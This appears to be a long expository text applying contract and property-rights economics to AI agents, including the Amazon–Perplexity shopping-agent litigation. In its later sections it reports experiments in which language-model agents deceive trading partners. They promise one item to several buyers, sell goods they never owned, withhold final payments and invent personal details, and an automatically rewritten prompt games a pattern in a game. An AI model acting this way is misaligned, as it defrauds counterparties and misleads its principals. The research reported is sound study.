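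### The assets in deals between agents

Five kinds of asset matter most when AI agents trade or work for each other. The table shows who usually controls each one when the contract is silent.

| Asset | Who usually decides | Investment this protects | Investment this discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights and fine-tuned parts** | The provider, if customers rent the model | Training the base model | A customer's work on tuning it |
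| **Stored memory** | The company that hosts the agent | Building the memory system | The user's effort to teach the agent |
| **Customer data** | The business that collected it, within privacy law | Collecting and organising the data | Other firms' services that need the data |
| **Account access** | The platform | Security and the design of the site | Adapting agents to the site |
| **Records of past performance** | The platform that collected them | Gathering and checking ratings | Good work by sellers that may want to move |

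A model's weights are the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning often produces a small file of adjustments that is useless without the base model, although the base model works without the file. If a data company tunes a rented model to a retailer's slang, the provider can make that work useless by retiring the base model. Owning the file therefore gives the data company little protection unless it also controls the base model. It can get close to that control by tuning an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But the provider of a closed model has good reason not to hand over its weights, because its investment is much larger than the data company's and serves thousands of other customers.

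Customers who rent a service also depend on the provider's decisions about it. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* describes a proposed class action against the AI company Perplexity. Two users allege that Perplexity sold fixed-term subscriptions and then, partway through the term, sharply cut what subscribers could use.

Memory raises a similar problem. An agent that has worked for the retailer for a year may have learned which suppliers deliver late and how the retailer likes its files. If the retailer cannot take this memory to another host, the current host can raise its price by up to the cost of teaching a new agent. A retailer that foresees this will teach its agent less or run the agent on its own computers.

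The party that holds a copy of a dataset often has more control over it than the legal owner. Suppose the dataset contract does not specify whether the data company may train its own models on the retailer's reviews. The retailer may have a good legal claim, but it would have to discover the training first.

A seller's ratings are worth little to anyone else, so the rule for indispensable parties implies that the seller should control them. But a seller that could edit its ratings would delete the bad ones. Letting the seller take a signed copy of its ratings to another platform would improve its outside option without letting it edit them.

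### Who decides whether an agent may use an account

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply property-rights theory to account access. They ask who decides whether an AI agent may search and buy in a shopper's account, as the shopper can already do by hand. They call the shopper's authority to allow this a delegation right. The shopper remains the account holder, can revoke the delegation at any time, and can give the agent only powers that the account already has. The right does not include free access to the platform's data or systems. It also differs from data portability, since a platform can let users export their data and still ban agents.

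In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each start by making an investment that no contract covers. The user sets out preferences and designs tasks, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds its security and payment systems. The value of automated account use depends on all three investments. Automated use also brings risks, such as fraud and leaked data, which fall as the provider invests more.

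The three then bargain, and each receives its Shapley value. This is the average amount that a party adds when the three join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements:

- Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent, so the user and the provider create nothing without its consent.
- Under user control, they can go ahead without the platform's cooperation, though they create less value than all three would together.
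- Under certified delegation, the platform has to admit agents that meet a published risk standard, and can refuse the rest.

Suppose the user and the provider could create 12 without the platform's cooperation. Under the Shapley formula, user control then gives each of them a sixth of this amount, or 2, more than platform control does, and gives the platform a third of it, or 4, less. Both have a stronger reason to invest, because investment by either would increase the 12. But the provider still receives only a third of the benefit from reducing risk, so it spends too little on safety.

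Zhang and Xu illustrate this with parameters they chose themselves:

| | Provider's investment | Total value after costs | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | 1.89 | 10.90 | – |
| **Platform control** | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| **User control** | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| **Certified delegation** | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

User control recovers very little of the shortfall here. Certification recovers much more, but mainly because the standard forces the provider to nearly double its investment. The model uses a single number for both an agent's usefulness and its safety, so a safety requirement also makes the agent more useful. In practice, a provider could spend a great deal on audit logs without making its agent any better at shopping. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their results cannot separate the two effects.

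The paper also acknowledges that a provider may need a subsidy or some other inducement to meet the best standard. By the model's formulas, the provider earns about 1.07 with certification and 1.34 without it, before any certification fee, if the other two investments stay the same. So the right to enter is not enough on its own to produce the last row of the table. Some of the reported figures also don't match the formulas. For example, the formulas give a gross output of about 16.8 for the ideal investments, but the paper reports 12.39.

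Providers invest less under platform control in all 14 variants of the model. This is the most robust result, and it follows almost directly from the assumption that the platform's veto leaves the user and the provider with nothing. Certified delegation beat both alternatives in 13 of the 14 variants.

The best arrangement depends on the kind of platform. In a simulation of online shopping, where agents save a lot of searching, user control did clearly better than platform control. In a simulation of a messaging service, where the platform's own systems contributed more and the risks were greater, the two did almost equally well. An agent that reads a user's messages also reads messages from people who never agreed to it.

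Certification also gives power to whoever runs it. A platform knows its own systems best but could use the standard to exclude rivals, and a government agency might not keep up with new agents. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agents it would certify.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and Meta

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon argued that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. According to CX Dive, Perplexity replied that Amazon did not believe in a customer's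 right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf".

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on August 4. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers. The court considered the assistant a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal law against unauthorised access or its Californian counterpart.

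Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling weakened one of Amazon's legal options, but it left others and did not give users a right to delegate. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote from the ruling in a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

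On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that using unauthorised agents violated the conditions they had agreed to. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity after that case returned to the district court. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

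In terms of Zhang and Xu's model, the August ruling made it easier for users and agents to operate without Amazon's consent, and the technical block made it harder again. A platform that can recognise and block an agent has most of the benefits of platform control, regardless of what the hacking statutes allow.

Certification could deal with some of Amazon's complaints. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Muse of not identifying itself and of apparently storing customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. An auditor could check both points. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and a safe agent would do this as much as an unsafe one. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, describes this as a dispute over who owns the customer relationship.

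Amazon also has its own shopping tools, including a chatbot called Rufus and a feature that buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. The article also reports that Amazon was talking to possible partners among outside agents. Amazon's veto therefore protects its investment in the site and gives it a strong position against any company that has already adapted an agent to the site. The theory treats the first effect as a benefit and the second as a drawback, but the court case will not measure either.

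### How well the theory fits AI agents

Property-rights theory assumes that contracts have gaps, but Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who can foresee their payoffs can often write a contract that rewards the investment anyway. In the hold-up game, a strict option created the same surplus of 14 as seller ownership, without needing a second customer. Ownership is the better tool mainly when the parties cannot rule out a new deal. AI agents have trouble ruling one out because they can trade on many platforms.

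Some evidence suggests that ownership responds to what contracts can cover. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) studied American trucking companies that installed computers to record how drivers drove. Drivers became less likely to own their trucks, especially on long hauls. Ownership had given drivers a reason to look after their trucks, but once a company could check their driving, it could own the trucks itself and reward careful driving directly. Reliable logs of how a customer uses a rented model might similarly make owning the model less important.

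The third premise, that the parties always agree on the best use of the asset, is harder to defend. It implies that ownership has no effect on how well the parties adapt to changes after signing. Transaction-cost theorists consider failures to adapt a central problem, and the Amazon dispute is a plausible example. If shopping by agents creates more value than it destroys, Amazon and Perplexity should have agreed on a fee and shared the gain, but they were still in court more than ten months after the lawsuit began. Perhaps Amazon would lose more from reduced advertising and added risk than shoppers would gain from the agents. Otherwise, the bargaining has failed. Zhang and Xu's model cannot represent such a failure because its three parties always cooperate in the end, so platform control reduces investment but never results in a platform blocking an agent.

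AI agents own nothing, but this is a smaller problem for the theory. Their principals own the assets and pay for the investments, so the principals' incentives are the ones that matter. This would change if the law let AI systems hold property in their own name.

A bigger difference is that somebody else can own an AI agent's skill. In Hart and Moore's theory, workers take their skills with them when they leave, so a firm that owns all the tools still has to bargain with its workers. An AI agent's skill lies in its weights and memory, and a firm that owns both doesn't have to bargain with the agent. A firm that rents the model has to bargain with the provider instead, as it would with a skilled worker, and the provider can withdraw the skill from every customer at once.

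The calculation also changes if the asset can be copied. A seller can deliver a physical unit to only one customer, so an outside offer of x raises its income from the buyer by only half of x. The seller can license a tuned model to both customers and collect 11 + x, so it adapts if x is at least 2, rather than the 4 needed for a physical unit. In this case, the theory understates how much ownership can encourage investment.

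But if the buyer receives its own copy before it pays and can run it without help, it has no reason to pay afterwards. The seller then earns only what other customers pay, so it adapts the model only if x is at least 8. The buyer might also undercut the seller by passing copies on. For an asset like this, the right to make copies matters more than the right to use it. A seller can keep that right by running the model on its own servers and selling access, but the buyer then depends on the seller for as long as it needs the model.

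## Repeated dealing and reputation in place of enforcement

A seller that runs a tuned model on its own servers could raise the price once the buyer has come to depend on it. It has a reason not to if the buyer's future orders are worth more than the extra money. Economists use the term "relational contract" for an agreement that the parties keep for the sake of future dealings rather than because someone enforces it. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) describe such agreements as widespread within and between firms.

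A relational contract can rest on facts that the parties can observe but a court cannot verify. If the data company guesses at the sarcastic reviews, the retailer can take its next order elsewhere without having to prove it.

### How much the future has to matter

In the one-shot hold-up game, the seller did not spend 8 to adapt a unit and raise its value from 10 to 22, because the buyer would then have paid almost nothing for it. Suppose instead that they trade repeatedly and the buyer promises a price p for every adapted unit. The seller adapts units until the buyer first breaks this promise. After that, the seller never adapts again, and the buyer gets ordinary units for almost nothing.

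Let d be the weight the buyer gives to a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now.

1. A buyer that breaks its promise keeps p.
2. From the next round on, it gets 10 per round instead of 22 − p, so it loses 12 − p each time.
3. Weighted by d, all these later losses add up to (12 − p) × d/(1 − d).
4. The buyer keeps its promise if this is at least p, which works out as p ≤ 12d.

The seller needs at least 8 to cover its cost. So 12d has to be at least 8, and d at least 2/3.

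AI agents may trade several times a day, in which case they lose little by waiting and d is mostly the probability of another round. If that probability is 2/3, the parties can expect two more rounds on average. At a price of 8, a buyer that breaks its promise saves 8 but loses 4 in each later round, so two more rounds are just enough to offset the saving.

The parties must not know which round is the last. If they did, the buyer would not pay in that round and the seller would not adapt. The buyer would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and by the same reasoning cooperation would fail in every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues therefore determined at random, after each round, whether CoopEval's repeated games continued.

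An AI agent cares about later rounds only if its training or instructions make it do so. In ContractSim, a warning about losing future contracts sharply reduced breaches. But in 240 runs with two models, Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that prompts that mentioned incentives did not detectably change how often the models completed their tasks. The two results are compatible because keeping a contract is a choice, while completing a hard task also takes ability.

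Having an enforcer guarantee part of the price does not help here, because it only moves some of the temptation to cheat from the buyer to the seller. Suppose a contract pays the seller 5 for any unit, and the buyer promises a bonus on top for an adapted one. The buyer now has less to gain by cheating, but the seller can deliver an ordinary unit and keep the 5. The seller will adapt the unit only if the bonus is at least 8 − 5d, and the buyer will pay the bonus only if it is at most 7d. Both conditions can hold only if d is at least 2/3, as before.

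Relational contracts can be simple. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows that the best ones often keep the same terms in every round, and that under moral hazard they need only two levels of pay. For example, a retailer could promise a bonus for labels it considers careful and nothing extra for the rest.

Baker and colleagues show that ownership also changes how tempted each side is to break a relational contract, so partners can choose the owner who makes their promises easier to keep. Suppose the seller owns the unit and another customer would pay 6 for it once it is adapted. The buyer can no longer push the price below 6, so breaking a promise to pay 8 saves it only 2, and a d of 1/3 is enough to sustain the promise. In a single deal with this buyer, an outside offer of 6 was too low.

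The threat to stop adapting forever is weak because, after a broken promise, the two sides together would gain by starting again, and a buyer that expects forgiveness has no reason to pay. The seller could instead take the buyer back for a fee, paid in advance. If d is 2/3 and the price is 8, resuming the relationship is worth 12 to the buyer, so a fee of 12 leaves it no better off than if the seller had refused.

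Repeated dealing is less effective at securing careful work when checks are unreliable. Su gives a formula for how much an agent must value its future with its principal before it will work carefully, if a single verified failure ends its bonuses for good. The formula assumes that careless work is always caught and careful work never fails. Take the earlier job in which care cost 10 and a check passed 90% of careful work and 60% of careless work. A bonus of 25 is too small to secure care in a single job. With repeated jobs, Su's formula gives a required weight of 1/6 on the next job. But careless work usually passes this check, and careful work fails one time in ten, which ends the bonuses even though the agent took care. Allowing for both raises the required weight to about 0.42.

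### When a better contract does harm

In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that a good enough formal contract can make relational contracts impossible. The parties keep a promise because breaking it would leave them with a worse alternative, and a better formal contract improves that alternative.

Suppose a new standard upgrade costs the seller 1 and makes an ordinary unit worth 13 to the buyer instead of 10, but adds nothing to a fully adapted unit. A court can verify the upgrade, so an ordinary contract can pay for it, and a buyer that has broken its promise can still get 12 per round instead of 10. Cheating therefore costs the buyer only 10 − p in each later round. The buyer will honour a price of at most 10d, so d has to be at least 4/5. The table shows the surplus per round.

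| Weight on the next round | Without the upgrade | With the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 2/3** | 10 | 12 |
| **From 2/3 to just under 4/5** | 14 | 12 |
| **4/5 or more** | 14 | 14 |

In the middle row, the upgrade destroys a relationship worth 14 and replaces it with a contract worth 12. Both sides might prefer that the upgrade did not exist, but neither can credibly promise not to use it after a quarrel. A platform that made mediocre deals between AI agents very easy to enforce could destroy better, informal deals in the same way.

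Formal contracts can also help. Suppose a court can verify one component of the adaptation, and that component costs 4 and adds 5 to the unit's value on its own. A contract pays the seller 4 for the component, so the buyer has to promise only the other 4. The contract also raises the buyer's fallback from 10 to 11, but the smaller promise matters more, so d has to be only 4/7. Whether a contract supports a relationship or undermines it depends on how much of the promise it replaces and how much it improves the fallback. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy later studied how formal contracts between firms might help partners adapt as events unfold.

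*Relational Contracting, Negotiation* likewise divides an agreement into a part that outsiders enforce and a part that the parties enforce themselves, and finds that the two can complement each other. It mentions organisations whose managers routinely let employees bend strict attendance rules. Such rules plausibly work because nobody wants them strictly applied again. If a contract lowered the buyer's fallback to 6, for instance, a d of 1/2 would be enough. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, also argue that trust and enforcement support each other.

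Language models seem to lean towards enforceable contracts. Yao and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025), in which language models acted as principals under moral hazard. The models chose enforceable incentive contracts where people in that role often chose a bonus based on trust, and reasoning models did so even more. This choice matches the equilibrium prediction and was sound within the game, because a promised bonus is worth little if the principal gains nothing by paying it.

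The same preference could be harmful in a long relationship. A retailer's agent that insisted on paying by test score would again get guesses on the sarcastic reviews, which a bonus for overall quality might have prevented. Nobody has yet had agents like those of Yao and colleagues play the hold-up game repeatedly to see whether the buyers start to pay.

### What counts as the same agent

Two agents can rely on a relational contract only if each knows that it is dealing with the same party as before. Reputation extends the threat of lost business to dealings between strangers, since a buyer that cheats one seller can lose the others as well. For this to work, sellers also need a record of the buyer's past conduct that they can trust.

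"The same agent" can mean several things. *Identity Is More Than Recall (2026)* distinguishes an agent's identity, meaning its declared properties and commitments, from its memory, which the agent can revise, and from its "body" of policies and procedures. The model that does the reasoning is another part. All of these differ from cryptographic identity, the proof that two runs of a program belong to the same party. A valid signature shows that somebody still holds the same key, but the model, memory and instructions behind it may all have changed.

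**Renaming** lets a cheat escape its record. If a buyer can return under a new name and sellers treat it like any other customer, it loses nothing by breaking a promise, however much it values the future. To deter this when the price is 8, a new name must cost the buyer at least 8/d, or about 8.9 if d is 0.9. The cost could be an entry fee, a bond or a run of poorly paid first jobs. Honest newcomers have to pay it too, and when d is only 2/3, the cost rises to 12 and uses up their entire gain.

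An agent that can copy itself can use one good record to cheat many partners at once. Suppose a buyer's agent normally places one order per round. It makes a hundred copies of itself and orders from a hundred sellers, all of whom rely on the same record. If it then pays none of them, it saves 800 and loses 4 in each later round, so honesty is more profitable only if it expects more than 200 further rounds. A platform could prevent this by capping an agent's open orders in proportion to its past trade. Copying can also help partners. If the copies really share a model and instructions, the behaviour of one is evidence about the rest, so a useful record builds up much faster than it could for a person.

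**Replacement** changes an agent's behaviour while its name stays the same. A principal can switch to another model or sell the account, and a provider can update the model without telling the other side. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, and a 30% chance that the seller will by then have switched to an agent that no longer adapts. The relationship then continues with a probability of 63%, which is below the 2/3 the buyer needs.

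A change of instructions can make an agent's record of success misleading. In the game described in Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent could earn a small reward for its own work, or give up that reward and pay to uncover a hazard facing another agent, which it could then warn. With its original instructions, the model Muse Spark 1.1 checked for the hazard in 51% of cases, and its team succeeded in 22%. After an automatic procedure rewrote the instructions, the team always succeeded, but Muse almost never checked. The new instructions exploited a pattern in the game, where the option that seemed most attractive was always the dangerous one. Removing the pattern reduced the success rate to 12.5%, and reversing it reduced the rate to zero. A reputation system that counted only successes would have given this agent a perfect record until it began to fail.

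### Who keeps the record

Su describes a ledger for a principal's dealings with its own long-lived agent, which records the agent's identifier, length of service, promotions and demotions, and how much memory it keeps. From these the software computes a continuity score between 0 and 1, which helps determine what the agent can expect in future. A reset reduces the score to zero. Part of the agent's pay, in computing credits, goes into a reserve, which the agent receives only if it stays through a minimum number of reviews. Su has tested the scheme's long-term effects only in a simulation whose agents were designed to value their future.

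A trading partner could not rely on such a ledger, because the principal that keeps it could also rewrite it. A public register would need independent evidence of each deal, such as signatures from both sides and proof of payment. Even then, one owner could commit fraud by trading with itself under two names. If the register accepted every payment as evidence, fictitious payments like those on the blockchain Base would count as good references.

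Deciding what to record is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues explain that indirect punishment works only if agents see enough of their partners' past and expect to play again. In a bare list of refusals, a seller that refused to adapt for a known cheat looks the same as one that never adapts for anyone. To tell them apart, a stranger needs to know whom each seller refused and how that partner had behaved before. If the record leaves this out, sellers may protect their reputations by no longer punishing cheats. But the models in *CoopEval* cooperated less when they saw the fuller record, possibly because they found it hard to interpret.

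For trade between firms, a simpler solution to several of these problems is to attach the record to the principal. A retailer remains the same party when it changes models. It loses future business if its new agent cheats, so it has good reason to test the agent first. Renaming is also harder for a firm with premises, staff and customers than for a piece of software. This solution helps much less with anonymous wallets, newly formed shell companies, or chains of delegated work where A does not know that C exists.

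Attaching the record to the firm does not make it more informative about quality. If a firm runs one model for large customers and a cheaper one for small customers, a good average can hide poor service to the small ones. Partners would want each entry to identify the model and the kind of job, but the firm may regard that information as a trade secret.

### Honesty as a trained disposition

An agent might also keep its promises because its developers trained it to. It would then do so even in the last round, when it has no future business to gain.

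Malenfant's game offers some evidence that current models have dispositions of this kind. In one version, the agent's partners were programs, and Malenfant varied how much the agent lost by helping and its share of the benefit, so it was clear when helping would leave the agent better off. GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when it stood to gain slightly and never when it stood to lose slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions in which helping reduced its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. All three understood the payoffs perfectly. In their explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

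Fable's generosity depended heavily on the setting. When agents played the whole game with one another, Fable looked for the hazard in 56% of cases if looking was free, in 6% at a moderate cost, and never at the highest cost. A model that reliably warns its partner of danger may also still withhold the last payment when instructed to maximise profit, as the models in ContractSim often did.

Whoever controls a model's training can also remove its disposition to cooperate. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf models cooperated more, and responded less to incentives, than they would if they were maximising their own payoffs. Further training could give a model either self-interested or moral preferences. General progress in AI doesn't clearly make models more cooperative. In the public goods games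 of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the models that defected or cooperated erratically were mainly reasoning models.

Competition can also reduce the share of honest buyers. Suppose honest buyers always pay the promised price for an adapted unit, the others pay nothing, and sellers cannot tell them apart. An honest buyer will promise at most 12, because it can get 10 from an ordinary unit. At that price, a seller covers its cost of 8 only if at least two thirds of buyers are honest. Each dishonest buyer earns 12 more per deal than an honest one, so if principals choose the agents that earn the most, the honest share will shrink until sellers stop adapting units. Tewolde and colleagues similarly object to relying on prompts and training, because both need well-meaning users or providers to apply them.

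The argument changes if sellers can recognise an honest agent, because they would then adapt only for honest buyers. Those buyers would get 14 per deal at a price of 8, while dishonest ones would get 10, so honesty would be more profitable even in a single deal. A sealed environment like the Airlock could in principle prove which model and instructions a buyer's agent runs on, and testers could publish how often that combination keeps its promises.

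But the buyer's principal could still block the payment, however honest its agent was. To reassure the seller, the principal would have to give the agent the money beforehand and the authority to pay without asking. The agent would then be acting as an enforcer that can see whether the seller really adapted the unit, which a court cannot. The seller would have to trust the judgment of an agent that works for the other side.

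## Transaction costs and the choice between hiring an agent and running one

A retailer that does not want to rely on another company's agent can run its own. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that firms do some work themselves, even though prices could coordinate it, because using a market has costs. Somebody has to find out what is on offer, negotiate terms and make sure that the other side keeps to them. A firm does a job itself when organising it internally costs less than these steps.

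Internal organisation must have costs too, or one giant firm would do everything. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Frank Knight, who observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit gives every firm a strong reason to keep growing. Economists have since attributed the limits on firms' growth to bureaucracy, the difficulty of passing on knowledge, and employees with aims of their own.

### Specificity, uncertainty and frequency

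Oliver Williamson turned Coase's comparison into predictions about particular deals. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) summarises the three features that matter in Williamson's theory. Asset specificity is how far investments are specialised to one deal, uncertainty is how hard it is to specify and monitor the terms, and frequency is how often the deal recurs. An ordinary purchase suits standard goods, and in-house work suits highly specialised ones. Long-term contracts and joint ventures lie in between.

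A small example shows how the comparison works. Suppose a job exposes k thousand dollars of specialised investment to later bargaining.

- An ordinary purchase costs nothing to set up, but the parties waste half of k on haggling and delay.
- A long-term contract costs 2 to negotiate and cuts the waste to a quarter of k.
- Doing the work in-house costs 5 to set up and avoids the waste.

The total cost is k/2 for the purchase, 2 + k/4 for the contract and 5 for in-house work. The purchase is cheapest if k is below 8, the contract if k is between 8 and 12, and in-house work if k is above 12.

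Frequency matters because the firm pays the set-up cost only once. If k is 6, a single job costs 3 by purchase, 3.5 under a contract and 5 in-house, so a purchase is cheapest. If the job comes up three times, the totals are 9, 6.5 and 5, so the firm should do it in-house. Uncertainty matters because it leaves more events outside the contract. If this raised the waste under a contract to half of k, the firm would have no reason to pay 2 to negotiate one, since a purchase would waste no more.

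Property-rights theory shares many concepts with Williamson's transaction-cost theory but places the loss at a different time. In property-rights theory, the parties invest too little beforehand because they foresee how they will bargain, and the bargaining itself goes smoothly. In Williamson's theory, the main loss comes after signing, when the parties haggle or fail to adjust to new circumstances. In the hold-up game, a property-rights theorist expects the seller not to adapt the unit. A transaction-cost theorist also worries that the seller will adapt it and then spend three months arguing over the price while the unit stands idle.

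Property-rights theorists also look for the owner whose residual control rights will encourage the most valuable investment, whereas transaction-cost theorists look for the arrangement that settles disagreements most cheaply. A manager can often settle them cheaply by giving an order.

### Coal contracts and car bodies

The best-known numbers come from a 1987 study by the economist Paul Joskow, which compared nearly 300 contracts between American electric utilities and coal suppliers. Some power stations stand beside a mine and depend on its coal, while others can buy from many mines by rail or barge. Contracts for plants beside a mine ran roughly 12 years longer than otherwise similar ones. Contracts for western coal ran about 11 years longer than those for eastern coal, which had more alternative suppliers and transport routes.

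Williamson's theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if contract length is just a matter of habit. But the pattern does not show which loss the parties were trying to avoid. A utility might want a long contract to prevent later quarrels, or a mine owner might refuse to dig without one.

The most famous case is more doubtful. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. It also bought 60% of the company that year, and bought the rest in 1926. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that hold-up had forced the merger. In their account, demand for closed bodies grew far more than anyone expected, and Fisher took advantage of the contract by using too much labour and refusing to build plants near General Motors' own.

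Coase reexamined the records and concluded in 2000 that none of this had happened. Fisher had built plants near its customer, General Motors, which already owned most of Fisher's shares during the supposed hold-up. Klein continued to defend a version of the original account. Whoever is right, the case is poor evidence of how often hold-up leads to mergers, because economists taught it for two decades before anyone examined the documents this closely.

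Later research on computing services gives broader support. Klotz describes a review of 191 articles on outsourcing, in which asset specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty most consistently predicted whether firms bought services or built their own. Detailed contracts and trust each contributed to successful outsourcing. Firms that outsourced mainly to save money were less satisfied than those with strategic reasons, which suggests that the quoted price leaves out much of the cost.

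### Which costs AI agents reduce

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could cut these costs dramatically. Software may soon be able to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very little cost. An agent can also bargain with many sellers at once and start much earlier than a person would bother to. In one of their examples, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

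The claim holds for some costs much better than for others.

| Cost | Likely change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding partners and prices** | Falls | Agents can query many sellers at once |
| **Negotiating and drafting** | Falls | Each extra offer or clause costs little |
| **Monitoring delivery and usage** | Falls | Software can keep complete logs |
| **Proving quality** | Mostly stays | Logs do not reveal care or good judgement |
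| **Hold-up** | Stays | The investment remains specialised |
| **Settling disputes** | Mostly stays | Someone still has to judge contested facts |
| **Sorting serious requests from junk** | Rises | Sending requests costs almost nothing |
| **Checking who is behind an agent** | Rises | Fake identities become cheap |

Even the fall in search costs depends on how well agents compare the offers they find. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft, agents bought restaurant meals and home repairs for customers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Newer models may compare offers more carefully.

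Cheaper drafting does not remove hold-up. The agents in the experiment by Yao and colleagues could read and apply an option contract, but the buyers still offered almost nothing for a unit that the seller had already adapted.

Proving quality is also harder when somebody has to answer for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the boundary of a task from the boundary of accountability. A company can quickly send a document to an outside agent, but it may not be able to pass on its responsibility for an audit or a medical decision. If it can't, it must keep control of the evidence and the review process, however cheap the outside work is.

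Some transaction costs rise partly because others fall. Suppose a data company spends $20 on computing to prepare a serious quote for the dataset deal. Three quotes would cost the companies $60 in total, but if the retailer's agent asks a hundred companies because asking is free, they would spend $2,000, most of the $2,500 that the deal adds. Data companies would then either stop answering or add the cost of failed bids to their prices. Shahidi and colleagues report a similar problem in hiring, where applicants with AI tools can flood employers with tailored letters. Small fees can help. For instance, the internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI agents for each page they collect.

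The abstract of their paper lists contract enforcement and identity checks among the costs that agents lower, but the body of the paper gives reasons to doubt this, at least for identity. It describes how one person can use agents to pose as many people, and how systems for proving that a user is a unique human would need mass adoption before they transformed markets.

### Broken promises in agent marketplaces

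Most experiments with agent marketplaces provide little evidence about enforcement, because the researchers left out the situations that require it. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al.), an offer lists items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent accepts it by paying. A seller cannot fail to deliver, and a customer who bought the wrong thing cannot get a refund. *Magentic Marketplace* mentions refunds and reviews only as possible additions.

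Anthropic's account of its trial among colleagues mentions no disputes. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned, which shows that both sides can keep a contract that was a mistake to make. Some agents invented personal details, such as a recent house move. That was harmless when arranging a day out with a dog, but inventing details in a description of goods could do harm.

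UNCITRAL's model law addresses transactions that AI models make for people, and ordinary contract law already covers many of them, so Anthropic goes too far when it writes that legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet". But under any framework, a buyer is unlikely to sue over a $12 item.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on non-performance. The researchers built three simulated second-hand markets, in each of which 100 agents spent 30 simulated days buying and selling goods based on eBay listings. They then had either the same model or a different one take over 20 of the agents for another week. These agents were given ordinary instructions, put under pressure to meet a sales deadline, or ordered to exploit other traders. The researchers tested five models this way in every market.

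The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so a seller could promise one phone to several buyers. All five models tried this even under ordinary instructions. Deadlines increased the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more conflicting promises.

| Instructions | Agreed deals completed despite missing goods or overstated condition | Average weekly earnings per agent |
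|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 15.4% | $20 |
| **Exploit other traders** | 33.4% | $33 |

With GPT-5.4, the share under hostile instructions was 55.5%. Most of the extra earnings came from selling goods that the sellers had never owned.

A deal counted as completed once both agents had confirmed it, whether or not the goods had arrived. A platform that released money from escrow on those confirmations would have paid many dishonest sellers. Reserving an item after the first accepted offer would easily stop sellers from promising it to more than one buyer, but it would not help a buyer whose phone arrived in worse condition than the listing stated. Agents could rate and report one another, but the simulation had no procedure for resolving disputes. Wang and colleagues therefore show how often agents break promises when enforcement is weak, and a working refund system would probably make this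 less frequent.

### Replaceable agents and accumulated memory

A buyer has less to fear from a supplier it can replace. Standard interfaces such as the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, make replacement easier. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) explains the saving by counting connections. Connecting 20 services directly to one another means maintaining 190 custom links, while connecting each to a shared protocol takes only 20.

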